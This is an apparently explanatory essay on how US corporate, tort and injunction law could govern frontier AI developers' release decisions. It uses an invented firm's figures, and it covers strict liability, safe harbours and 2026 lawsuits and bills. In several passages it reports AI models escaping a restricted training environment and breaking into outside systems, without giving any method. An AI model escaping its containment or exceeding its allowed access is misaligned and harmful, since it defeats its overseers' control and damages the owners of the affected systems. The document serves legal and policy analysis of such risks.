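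The harm done by delay is a much better reason for deference, because it falls on outsiders too. Legal risk also favors delay, since people hurt by a release can sue and people hurt by its absence usually can't. A firm collects only part of the value its users get, so it might wait longer than the public would like. But this is a reason for reviewers to count the benefits of a release, not a reason to forgo review. Better design can also make review less burdensome. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration now lets manufacturers describe planned software changes in advance.

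ICLE's point about waiting for information applies equally to releases. A firm can still release a model after holding it back for three months, but it can't take back a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, once it has published them. ICLE's favourite precedent is a 2004 law on commercial spaceflight, under which the government put off writing detailed safety rules for passenger spacecraft while companies gained experience. The law required companies to tell passengers the risks in writing and get their consent, and the government kept its power to protect everyone on the ground. Congress was lenient about risks to people who had agreed to them, but most people whom a dangerous model might hurt have not agreed to the risk.

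Competition weakens the case for waiting if a rival's model would do the same harm. In the invented example, testing for three months saves society $2bn on average and costs $1bn. If there is an even chance that criminals could use an equally dangerous rival model instead, the saving falls to $1bn, which no longer exceeds the cost. A reviewer can ask for evidence that such a model exists and is as dangerous. But directors have neither the expertise nor the mandate to decide for everyone else whether a country should accept more risk to stay ahead of another.

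### What banks suggest about AI developers

Chancellor Allen assumed that one company's failure doesn't hurt the rest of an investor's portfolio. Armour and Gordon, in *Systemic Harms and Shareholder Value* (2014), argue that this is false for systemically important banks, whose failure would damage the wider economy. They imagine a bank worth $1m. Its manager owns half, and diversified shareholders, who also have $100m in other companies, own the other half. A risky strategy has a 90% chance of earning $333,000 and a 10% chance of destroying the bank, which would cut the value of the shareholders' other investments by 10%.

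| Expected result of the risky strategy | Manager | Diversified shareholders |
|---|---|---|
| On their half of the bank | gain of $100,000 | gain of $100,000 |
| On their other shares | none | loss of $1,000,000 |
| Total | gain of $100,000 | loss of $900,000 |

The bank's share price would still rise, because it reflects only the bank's own expected earnings. So a manager who follows the share price takes a risk that most of the bank's owners would reject, and a legal rule that encourages risk-taking makes those owners worse off.

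Armour and Gordon therefore want directors of these banks to face ordinary negligence review. Directors would have to oversee business risks as well as legal compliance, and following industry practice wouldn't be enough, since the whole industry might be reckless. Managers whose pay rises with the share price would have to disclose the risks to an independent committee or give back what they had gained. New York courts had already held bank directors to a stricter standard in 1880 and 1940, before deposit insurance made such suits seem less necessary. Armour and Gordon say they are much more confident about the problem than about their solution.

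Diversified investors in an AI developer might also prefer caution, depending on how much a disaster would damage other companies. In the invented example, waiting costs the firm a net $0.5bn and cuts the chance of disaster by 1 in 1,000. Suppose its shareholders own the same fraction of every other company. If a disaster would do more than $500bn of uncompensated damage to those other companies, which is a third of the harm that the firm couldn't pay for, the shareholders would be better off if the firm waited. A cyberattack that shut down banks and factories might well do that much damage. A disaster that mainly killed people might not, because deaths lower a portfolio's value only if they lower profits.

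Armour and Gordon doubt that their argument extends far beyond finance. After an oil spill or a nuclear accident, injured people can sue for direct harm, and governments tend to make the company pay instead of rescuing it. BP had recorded charges of $42.7bn for the Deepwater Horizon disaster by the end of 2013. An AI developer falls somewhere between a bank and an industrial company like BP. Like a bank, it could owe far more than it is worth. And if its model caused purely financial losses across the economy, victims generally couldn't recover them in an injury suit. Armour and Gordon give faulty software as a possible example of such losses outside banking.

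Their diagnosis fits AI developers better than their remedy does. Shareholders could sue when a bank suffered a large loss, even if it survived, as JPMorgan did when one group of trades cost it $6bn. Bad risk management often causes such losses long before a bank collapses. But an AI developer that takes a 1 in 500 risk of disaster will usually make money, so its shareholders will have no loss to sue over until the disaster happens.

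Critics would also say that negligence liability scares off good directors. To answer this, Armour and Gordon would limit damages to roughly what directors have earned from the job, and restrict insurance so that directors pay out of their own pockets. Their proposal would address the ruinous liability that worried Allen, but it wouldn't stop directors from being too careful, since the firm pays for extra precautions and the directors keep their fees. Britain, where directors already owe ordinary care, is a poor test of how liability affects them because hardly anyone enforces the duty. According to Armour and Gordon, British regulators pursued only one senior banker over the 2008 crisis and fined him about $750,000, a fifth of what he had earned in a single year.

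### Horton's exception for social issues

Horton would remove the business judgment rule's protection from any decision that raises a "significant social policy issue", such as climate change or human rights. Shareholders would have to show that a decision raised such an issue. The board would then have to prove that it had followed a reasonable process and chosen one of several reasonable options. If it couldn't, the court would block the decision. Horton's example is an electricity company that chooses a coal plant over gas, solar, wind or water. A judge would almost certainly dismiss the shareholders' case under current law, but Horton's test would make the directors explain why they rejected the cleaner options.

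A frontier model with dangerous capabilities would surely qualify for the exception. The hypothetical board would have to explain why it turned down three more months of testing and whether it had considered releasing the model only to selected customers. Because the remedy is a court order rather than damages, the proposal avoids the charter clauses that excuse directors from paying damages, as well as the worst of the hindsight problem. But shareholders would have to learn about the plan before the release, and boards seldom announce the risks they have decided to take. The exception would also cover a decision to hold a model back, so shareholders who thought the company too cautious could use it.

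Horton assumes that investors don't want profits that come from harming people. That is true of many investors, but his test still leaves enforcement to them. Global Solutions Initiative's *Addressing Excessive Risk Taking in the Financial Sector* and *Misalignment*, an article on corporate risk-taking and public duty, both warn against assuming that investors will oppose excessive risks. Even diversified investors may do little to prevent such risks. Armour and Gordon observe that fund managers compete on relative performance, so they have little reason to pay to prevent a crash that would hurt them all equally.

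### Lessons from tobacco and asbestos

Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, wrote the opinion that let the Blue Bell shareholders' suit go ahead, but on AI he puts the law that protects outsiders first. Strine's *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* (2025) reviews the history of tobacco, asbestos, leaded petrol, opioids and PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals. He calls it nonsense to argue, as corporate lawyers often do, that shareholders have every reason to avoid harming others because they get paid only after everyone else. Companies paid out profits for years, investors often got back more than they had put in, and the victims never received full compensation. Likewise, any money the invented firm pays to shareholders before a disaster won't be available to compensate the people it harms.

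Strine would start with strict liability for companies whose AI harms people. Once there were reliable ways to prove a system safe, the law might allow a defence for companies that had taken proper care. A company could never excuse itself by saying it didn't understand its own AI. If the company that caused the harm couldn't pay, liability would pass up the chain of ownership, ultimately to individual investors.

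Strict liability alone wouldn't change the invented firm's decision, but making investors pay from their own money could. Until the 1930s, many American states imposed "double liability" on bank shareholders, who could lose their investment and roughly as much again. If the same rule applied to the invented firm's market value, its investors could lose $1 trillion, the point at which the firm no longer gains by releasing early. Collecting the money from millions of pension savers would be hard.

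Strine accepts that rival blocs of countries are racing to build AI and that nobody can stop innovation. He concludes that democracies should agree on common rules, because a dangerous system is dangerous everywhere, whoever makes it. He also writes that developing AI quickly and carelessly will not fix any urgent problem. ICLE's example of tumour software is a fair reply if he is objecting to speed, but a much weaker one if he is objecting to carelessness.

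### When the firm itself predicts catastrophe

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Directors of most companies don't describe their products this way. If the signatories meant it, courts that defer to their decisions to deploy AI would be applying a rule made for lost investments to a completely different kind of danger. If they didn't, their other statements about risk are harder to trust.

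An executive may honestly think that AI in general could be catastrophic and that a particular model, after testing, is not, so a warning about the whole field is weak evidence that a given release was careless. Punishing such warnings would also be unwise, because Delaware's rules on bad faith already give executives a reason to keep quiet about dangers. Similarly, American evidence law bars injured people from using repairs made after an accident to prove negligence, partly so that owners won't put off the repairs.

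Courts could follow the same approach and refuse to treat a frank warning as proof of fault, and they could do so without deferring to the company. How closely a judge reviews a deployment should depend on what the model can do, so that a company that warns the public is treated no more harshly than a rival that stays silent about an equally dangerous model. OpenAI's finding that Astra had reached its Critical level is a far better reason for close review than anything its chief executive has signed. But if that finding brought stricter review, developers would have a reason to set their thresholds higher, so someone else would have to set them.

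## How much deference does a firm get when people harmed by its AI sue?

Officially, courts give the firm very little deference. The business judgment rule protects directors against claims that they failed their company, so it doesn't apply when a stranger hurt by a model sues the company for her own injury. As van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, tort law, which covers compensation for injuries, requires everyone to take reasonable care not to harm other people or their property. A developer owes that care to anyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, including people who have never used its models.

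Board minutes showing a careful debate would probably defeat a lawsuit by the invented firm's shareholders, but if an injured stranger sued, the firm could use them only as evidence. A jury might accept that the board had thought hard and still find that no reasonable company would have released the model. But the stranger has to prove her case, and the rules on proof give firms much of the protection that the negligence standard denies them.

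### The Hand formula

The best-known formula for reasonable care comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand compared the probability that a barge would break loose (P), the loss if it did (L) and the burden of preventing it (B). An owner is careless if B is less than P × L.

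Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so P should be the reduction in the probability of harm. In the invented example, the precaution would cut the expected loss by $2bn and its burden is $1bn, so releasing now is careless. The formula matches society's calculation rather than the firm's because it counts the whole loss, whoever suffers it and whether or not the firm could pay.

It would settle less in a real case. Courts also consider the social value of a risky activity, so the firm's lawyers would count what users lose by waiting as part of the burden. They would also dispute the estimate of the risk.

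Jurors seldom calculate whether a precaution was worth its cost, since judges usually ask them only what a reasonably careful person would have done. In experiments by the economist Kip Viscusi, mock jurors tended to punish companies more heavily for having weighed safety against cost, which gives firms a reason not to write such calculations down.

### Defective design

People hurt by a product can also claim that its design was defective. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, and many American courts expect the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative that would have prevented the injury. Some courts ask instead whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect.

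A claimant who argues that a firm should have tested its model for three more months would have to identify the design change those tests would have led to, such as a filter that blocked a certain kind of attack code, because testing is not itself a design. The claimant would also have to show that the change would have worked without making the model much worse for other users. This is hard to do without access to the model.

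A claimant who alleges a defective design may not have to discuss the firm's behaviour at all. Pennsylvania's highest court held in *Sullivan v. Werner Co.* (2023) that a manufacturer can't defend a design under the risk-utility test by showing that it met industry standards or government regulations, because such evidence shifts attention from the product to the manufacturer's conduct. By that reasoning, a Pennsylvania jury might never hear how carefully an AI firm had followed its safety framework. California's courts allow evidence of industry practice for a narrower purpose, to help show whether a safer design was feasible and what it would have cost.

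This depends on whether the law treats a model as a product. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues found that American courts had usually not treated software as a product unless it was built into a physical object. The European Union's new product liability directive does treat software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, people who are hurt don't have to prove carelessness, and a court can presume a defect, or its link to the injury, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

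### When the whole industry does the same

A developer accused of carelessness will probably reply that it tested as much as its competitors did. Hand rejected that kind of argument in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs lost their barges in a storm that they would have avoided if they had carried working radios and heard the forecasts. Some tug crews had radios but many didn't, so the owners could say they had followed a common practice. Hand held them liable anyway, because an entire trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

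Industry custom counts as evidence, and failing to do what most competitors do is strong evidence of carelessness. But a court can decide that every frontier developer tests too little. The main exception is medicine, where the profession's own practice largely defines proper care. But AI engineers, unlike doctors, don't have licences that regulators can take away.

*An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) examines how courts handle technical standards. Hurwitz and Lu searched Westlaw, a legal database, for terms such as "industry standard" close to "liability", and kept 107 cases with relevant discussion. Many of the cases they describe involve ladders, forklifts, vehicles and other machinery. They found that complying with a standard almost never settled a case in the defendant's favour, and that breaking one was rarely enough to lose it.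 They were most surprised that judges mainly treated standards as a problem of evidence, asking whether showing jurors a standard would help them or mislead them into thinking it was the law.

The sample can show how courts argue, but not how often defendants win. Hurwitz and Lu say it isn't comprehensive or large enough for statistical analysis. They used ChatGPT to look for patterns and draft parts of the article, which they then revised. Reported decisions also leave out the many cases that settle, so a survey like this one won't show whether certificates often persuade claimants to accept less money.

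The date of a standard mattered in several of the cases. In a Mississippi case, an engineering standard published in 1975 couldn't by itself prove what the industry had known in 1974. In another case, a federal appeals court let an expert use a later standard to show that a safer design had been possible. Both rules will often apply to AI developers, because they release models faster than anyone writes standards for them. Hurwitz and Lu also doubt that the first AI standards deserve much weight, since custom is worth following when it reflects long experience and the AI industry has had little.

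A developer's own safety framework can count against it, because courts in some cases have treated a company's departure from its own safety practice as evidence of negligence. But a published promise usually doesn't create a legal duty to strangers unless someone relied on it or it made the danger worse.

### How firms regain some protection

Meeting a government regulation normally shows only that a firm did the minimum, but judges usually refuse to award punitive damages against a firm that followed the relevant standards.

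Occasionally a federal rule blocks an injury claim. In 2000 the US Supreme Court rejected a claim that Honda should have fitted an airbag, because the federal safety rule had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several kinds of restraint. In 2008 it blocked certain claims over medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved individually before sale. A year later it allowed a claim over a drug label that the FDA had approved, because Congress had not clearly meant to displace such suits. Injury law is mostly state law, so much will depend on the wording of any federal AI statute. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that a draft under negotiation in September would impose a duty of care on AI firms and override state AI laws. If it also overrode state injury claims, it could protect developers more than any ruling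 on reasonable care would.

The need for expert witnesses is another obstacle for claimants, because jurors can't judge a safety evaluation unaided and judges exclude experts whose methods look unreliable. An expert who applies a recognised standard step by step will probably be allowed to testify, but one who says only that the industry should do better may not be enough. In a 2012 California case, a claimant against a hotel company relied on that kind of expert and lost without a trial. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, a jury can find a whole industry's practice negligent, but the claimant first needs a credible witness to explain what the industry should have done, and many of the people who understand frontier testing work for the developers.

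Proving causation may be the plaintiff's biggest difficulty. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses AI to steal someone's bank details. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which model. If she does, the developer can blame the criminal, and some courts will accept that argument if they consider the misuse unforeseeable. Developers' public warnings about misuse make it harder to claim that it was unforeseeable. But courts have sometimes protected gun manufacturers from liability even for foreseeable misuse of their products, and states may differ in how they treat AI.

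The claimant must also show that proper care would have prevented her injury. American civil courts usually require her to show that this is more likely than not, meaning a probability above 50%. On the invented figures, testing halves the risk, so half of the disasters that follow an early release would have happened anyway. With only these statistics, she reaches exactly 50% and loses, even though the firm was careless. She would need evidence that three more months of testing would have found the particular flaw that injured her.

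### Cases against AI companies

The leading American ruling so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son became attached to one of them and died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (2026) describes the ruling as treating the chatbot as a product, and notes that the judge also allowed claims against Google, which had supplied the computing infrastructure.

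The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeal court will review the ruling and other judges are free to disagree with it. In October, Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company blamed high costs together with possible liabilities from lawsuits and its dealings with regulators. Bankruptcy generally pauses lawsuits against a company, and people with claims must share what remains with its other creditors. Character Technologies may be unable to pay all the claims against it, even though they came from individual families rather than a catastrophe. This makes the claims against Google more important, since a supplier with far more money may be the only defendant worth suing.

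Claims about harmful design have also succeeded against social media companies. In March 2026 a jury awarded $6m against Meta and Google to a young woman who said their platforms were built to be addictive and had damaged her mental health. Claimants sue over design to try to get around a federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. That law probably protects chatbot developers less, because a chatbot writes its own replies.

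The pending cases over ChatGPT more directly concern a decision to deploy. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing of its GPT-4o model into about a week so that it could launch ahead of Google. OpenAI denies responsibility, has blamed misuse of the service, and argues that ChatGPT is not a product. If it wins that last argument, claimants will lose the design-defect claim and the more favourable rules that some states attach to it. They can still sue for negligence, which covers services as well as products and better fits the allegation about rushed testing. A jury could then decide whether a developer should have waited, and the company's wish to beat a competitor would not be a defence.

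### The case for strict liability

Strict liability would spare courts from deciding how careful a developer should have been. American courts already apply it to abnormally dangerous activities such as storing explosives in a town, and they once applied it to early aviation. To decide whether an activity qualifies, they consider how large the risk is, whether reasonable care can reduce it, how common the activity is and what it contributes to society. Frontier AI might qualify on some of these grounds, but van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts rarely add new activities, and seldom apply the rule to manufacturers for dangerous products they have already sold.

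Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has argued since 2024 that courts or legislatures should apply strict liability to advanced AI. One reason he gives is that it is hard to prove what a developer should have done when nobody yet knows how to make these systems safe. The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) adds that strict liability would move the risk from society to the companies that hope to earn the revenue.

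It doesn't solve the problem of a firm that can't pay. The table below shows the hypothetical firm's expected costs, assuming courts would find an early release careless and a tested one careful.

| Rule | Release now | Test first |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $1bn | $1.5bn |
| Negligence, if the firm pays for any disaster after a careless release | $1bn | $1bn |
| Negligence, if the firm pays only for disasters that testing would have prevented | $0.5bn | $1bn |

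Under strict liability, claimants don't have to prove carelessness, but the firm is $0.5bn better off releasing early than testing first. The same is true under negligence if courts apply the causation rule exactly. If they skipped the causation question, the firm would do equally well either way, because testing would then free it from liability.

Weil proposes that when a model causes a smaller accident that could have been far worse, the developer should pay punitive damages for the risk it took, so that it pays for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens. An early release by the invented firm has a 1 in 500 chance of causing $1.5 trillion of harm beyond what the firm is worth, an average of $3bn per release that the firm could never pay. Suppose that 1 in 10 such releases also causes a minor accident through the same flaw. Punitive damages of $30bn for each minor accident would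 cost the firm $3bn per release on average. This would raise its expected cost of releasing now to $4bn, the same as the expected cost to society. If testing also halved the chance of minor accidents, the firm's expected cost of testing first would be $3bn, and it would wait.

American courts would resist such large punitive damages. Judges normally reserve punitive damages for reckless or malicious conduct, and the Supreme Court has said that few awards more than nine times the ordinary damages will be constitutional. If the minor accident did $100m of damage, $30bn would be 300 times as much. Setting the award also requires an estimate of the catastrophic risk, and strict liability was supposed to make such estimates unnecessary. Some catastrophes may also happen without a minor accident first.

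Weil would also require developers to carry insurance. An insurer could refuse to cover a reckless release, or charge more for it, but only if it could estimate the risk reliably. Insurers also could not cover the whole loss. America's compulsory insurance scheme for nuclear power stations, which includes a fund that all operators must pay into after a serious accident, provides about $16bn, less than 1% of the loss in the invented example.

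### Strict liability in the Senate

Strict liability for AI developers gained support in Washington after several developers disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, urged Congress at a September 30 hearing to adopt it. He also said that prosecutors may struggle to use hacking laws, which often require proof of intent.

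The bill that followed is considerably milder. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy had introduced it by October 1. Hawley had said that it would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so it is harder to prove than negligence, for which people can already sue under state law. The bill adds another way to sue if it leaves those state claims in place, but if it replaces them, developers will be harder to sue successfully than they are now.

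Other Republicans at the hearing worried more about falling behind China. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published draft legislation on October 7 that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu 2026). Any of these bills that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce them.

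Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, warns that strict liability might not work, and might curtail open-source AI. A developer that publishes its model's weights can't watch how people use the model or fix every copy. It usually earns little from those users, yet it would owe damages for what any of them did. Some developers would stop publishing, while a foreign one with no American assets could ignore the judgments. The same loss of control makes a published model more dangerous if it has serious hacking skills, so the objection is much stronger for modest models than for the most capable ones. The European directive exempts free and open-source software only when it is supplied outside any commercial activity. Kahn also suggests that strict liability could push AI companies into their customers' businesses, because a developer that has to pay for customers' mistakes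 may prefer to do the work itself.

### Safe harbours

Many AI companies would prefer a safe harbour, which protects firms from lawsuits if they follow stated procedures. Supporters argue that it rewards firms for testing and documentation, and spares them from being judged by juries who already know that the release ended badly.

Proposals differ in what a firm must do to gain legal protection. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect developers when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their AI to serve clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish documents describing the model and its intended behaviour, and keep them up to date. Reckless developers would get no protection. California's SB 813, also from 2025, would have let approved private bodies certify developers, who could then use the certificate as a defence in suits over injuries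 and property damage. Neither passed that year.

SB 3444, a 2026 Illinois bill that OpenAI supported, would as introduced protect a frontier developer from liability for critical harms, such as 100 deaths or $1bn of property damage. The developer must have published its safety protocol and transparency reports, and must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. If the invented firm published those documents and released its model now, its expected liability would fall from $1bn to almost nothing, unless a claimant could prove recklessness, while testing would still cost $1bn. If the bill protected only firms that did the extra testing, the firm would still face $1bn in expected liability for releasing early, but none if it waited.

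Some states already give makers of ordinary products limited protection for meeting government standards. Michigan law presumes that a manufacturer isn't liable if its product met the relevant federal standards, but the claimant can rebut the presumption. In a Texas case involving Toyota, claimants were able to fight a similar presumption with evidence that a federal vehicle standard was inadequate to protect the public. Michigan once went much further for medicines, treating FDA approval as close to conclusive against liability, with a few exceptions. Its legislature voted to repeal that protection in 2023.

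The FDA reviews a drug company's evidence before it approves a drug, and Michigan still decided that approval shouldn't be enough to defeat a lawsuit. A developer that publishes its own test results has had no comparable review, so its documents justify less protection. A rebuttable presumption in the developer's favor, limited to the dangers an independent body had checked, would still reward testing. If that body had checked a model only for help with biological weapons, for example, the developer would have no special protection when criminals used the model to shut down a hospital.

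## Can a court stop a release before anyone is harmed?

A court can stop a release in advance by issuing an injunction, an order to do or not do something. Against a catastrophic risk, an injunction can be far more useful than damages, because no firm could pay for the harm afterwards. But judges regard injunctions as an exceptional remedy, and they can reject a case on several grounds without deciding whether the release is safe. By mid-November 2026, courts in Florida and California had been asked to stop companies from developing new models, and neither had ruled.

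### What a plaintiff must show

A plaintiff who can't wait for a trial can ask for a preliminary injunction. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that a plaintiff in federal court must show that she will probably win the case, that she will probably suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favours her, and that the order would serve the public interest. Harm is irreparable if money couldn't make up for it later. Death qualifies, and so can a loss that the defendant couldn't afford to compensate, like most of the $2 trillion in the invented example.

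*Winter* concerned Navy sonar exercises off southern California, which environmental groups said were hurting whales. The lower courts had restricted the exercises partly because irreparable harm was possible. The Supreme Court held that such harm must be likely, and it accepted senior officers' judgment that the restrictions would make the training less realistic. The hypothetical release has a 1 in 500 chance of causing a disaster, and no judge could call that likely. The plaintiff would therefore lose, even though three more months of testing would leave society $1bn better off. She could try to persuade the judge that exposure to the risk is itself the harm.

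In a 1986 case between two medical suppliers, the federal appeals judge Richard Posner proposed a formula that suits small risks of huge losses better. A judge would grant the order if P × Hp is greater than (1 − P) × Hd, where P is the plaintiff's chance of winning at trial, Hp is the harm to her if the judge wrongly refuses the order, and Hd is the harm to the defendant if the judge wrongly grants it. For the invented release, counting everyone's losses on the plaintiff's side, Hp is the $2bn that testing saves and Hd is the $1bn that delay costs, so the judge should stop the release if the plaintiff has more than a 1 in 3 chance of winning. If the judge also counts another $1bn that users lose by waiting, she needs more than a 1 in 2 chance. Few judges do this arithmetic openly, and the Supreme Court has never adopted the formula.

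State courts apply their own versions of the test, and some are easier for governments to meet. Florida's appeal courts have presumed irreparable harm when a government sues to enforce the law. In California, if a government sues under a law that provides for injunctions and will probably win, judges presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. A charity gets neither presumption. Private plaintiffs usually also have to post security to compensate the defendant if the order turns out to be wrong. Few charities could post $1bn, though federal judges sometimes accept a token amount in public-interest cases.

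### Florida's motion against OpenAI

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in state court in Highlands County on June 1, 2026. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists claims for deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability, fraud and public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with something the whole public is entitled to, such as health or safety. OpenAI first moved the case to federal court. It argued that the suit raised questions of federal law because the complaint refers to a federal statute on children's online privacy, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). Florida replied that it was suing only under state law, and by late September the case was back in Highlands County.

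On September 28 Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction. He wants OpenAI barred from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, and minors in Florida barred from using ChatGPT (Stan 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). He also wants the judge to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting the chatbot's safety and from designing it to talk in the first person or prolong conversations. His central argument is that OpenAI can't properly regulate its own technology (Walker and Lotz 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*).

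Florida also argues that OpenAI's leaders have already endorsed the order by calling publicly for a slowdown: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." But a company can sincerely want a rule that binds everyone and still object to an order that binds only itself. The order's wording is a bigger problem. Courts must state in reasonable detail what an injunction forbids, and "independent safety guardrails" leaves open who counts as independent and how good the guardrails must be. A judge would have to settle both questions and then monitor OpenAI's compliance for months or years.

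Accounts differ on whether Florida's motion made OpenAI pause its training. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) relays a Reuters report that an OpenAI spokesperson said the company paused after Florida's filing. But Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (2026) reported for the Associated Press on September 26, two days before the motion, that OpenAI had announced the pause. The spokesperson may have meant the June complaint, which would fit the dates, but OpenAI gave a different reason for pausing.

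TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) says OpenAI paused training because a research model got out of a restricted training environment on September 20. A later Reuters story, carried by KSL as *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, dates the incident to September 2. September 20 is probably right, because Kahn wrote on September 26 in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026) that the escape had happened the previous weekend.

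When Florida filed its motion, OpenAI had already stopped much of what the state wanted a judge to control. It resumed training three days later, on October 1, after adding safeguards and cutting off its frontier training from the internet. American courts usually reject the argument that a case is pointless because the defendant has stopped, if the defendant could easily start again. Florida's motion was still pending on November 13. OpenAI itself decided when it was safe to restart. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, which a judge deciding the motion would want to know about.

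### Eight states and four nonprofits

Eight more states sued OpenAI in mid-October. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separately in their own courts on October 14, according to AP's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), and Iowa is the eighth. The suits rely on state consumer protection laws, which generally let attorneys general seek penalties and court orders. The states allege that ChatGPT has harmed children and deceived adults, and that OpenAI knew its agents might attack other systems but led people to think it tested its products adequately. Nagle (2026), in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging It Misled the Public About ChatGPT's Safety*, describes the suits as coordinated claims that OpenAI concealed the risks.

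OpenAI said in a public statement that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT, and that its review of misbehaving models had found nothing close to July's break-in at Hugging Face.

A deception claim is easier for a judge to decide than a claim that a release was too risky, because the judge compares what OpenAI told the public with what its staff knew and doesn't have to decide how much risk is acceptable. If the claim succeeded, the court would probably order OpenAI to correct its statements. But the company could comply by describing the danger honestly and releasing the model anyway. The states may get more from a settlement. In August, Meta agreed to add child-safety measures and pay $18bn to settle similar claims by nearly every state.

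The broadest request came on November 12, when four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco Superior Court. The plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs want the court to bar the developers from building or deploying more capable systems, and from letting AI systems conduct or direct research into such systems on their own. None of the companies had filed a response by November 13.

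The nonprofits are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. They say it is unlawful to develop superintelligence, or to deploy systems that pose catastrophic risks, break into other people's computers or can escape their developers' control. They also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance. That argument matters a great deal because no statute specifically prohibits most of these practices. The unfairness claim might help too, because some California courts decide such claims by weighing a practice's harm against its usefulness. This is merits review, which is about the least deferential test a release could face.

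Much of the early evidence in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* comes from the defendants. The nonprofits quote Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of about a 25% chance that the future with AI goes "really, really badly". They also cite a warning in Anthropic's filing to go public that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The insurance warning helps show that harm would be irreparable. Amodei's estimate is much less useful because it covers all of AI over many years, while the judge has to decide about particular companies and models.

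### Ways to avoid the question

American judges can decline to decide whether a release is too dangerous, and defendants will give them several reasons to. A judge can accept any of these reasons without finding that the company was right, but dismissing the case lets the release go ahead, so the practical effect is the same as complete deference.

To have standing to sue in federal court, a plaintiff must show an actual or imminent injury to herself that the defendant caused and a court could remedy. In 2008 two men sued in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. A federal appeals court ruled in 2010 that they lacked standing, partly because they hadn't shown a credible threat of harm. People who sue AI developers have a much better argument on that point, because OpenAI has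 classified one of its models as Critical, whereas the collider's scientists had reviewed the danger and dismissed it.

The nonprofits say they have had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from the companies' models (ABC News, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). In 2024 the US Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from doctors' groups opposed to an abortion drug, holding that an organisation can't create standing through its own spending. California's courts are more open to this argument. The state's Unfair Competition Law requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property, but in 2023 its Supreme Court held that staff time a medical association had spent responding to an insurer's policy could count. The four nonprofits were therefore sensible to sue in a state court. A state attorney general doesn't have to show such a loss.

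Under the ripeness doctrine, a court may refuse to hear a dispute that depends on events that might never happen. A developer can therefore argue that nobody knows what its next model will be able to do or what safeguards it will have. This objection is reasonable against a ban on all future models but weak against an order about a finished model with test results. However, a firm may release a model only a few days after it is finished and tested, and if the firm publishes the weights, an order after release comes too late. Unless someone tells the court when a dangerous model is nearly ready, any request to stop its release will seem premature until it is too late to help.

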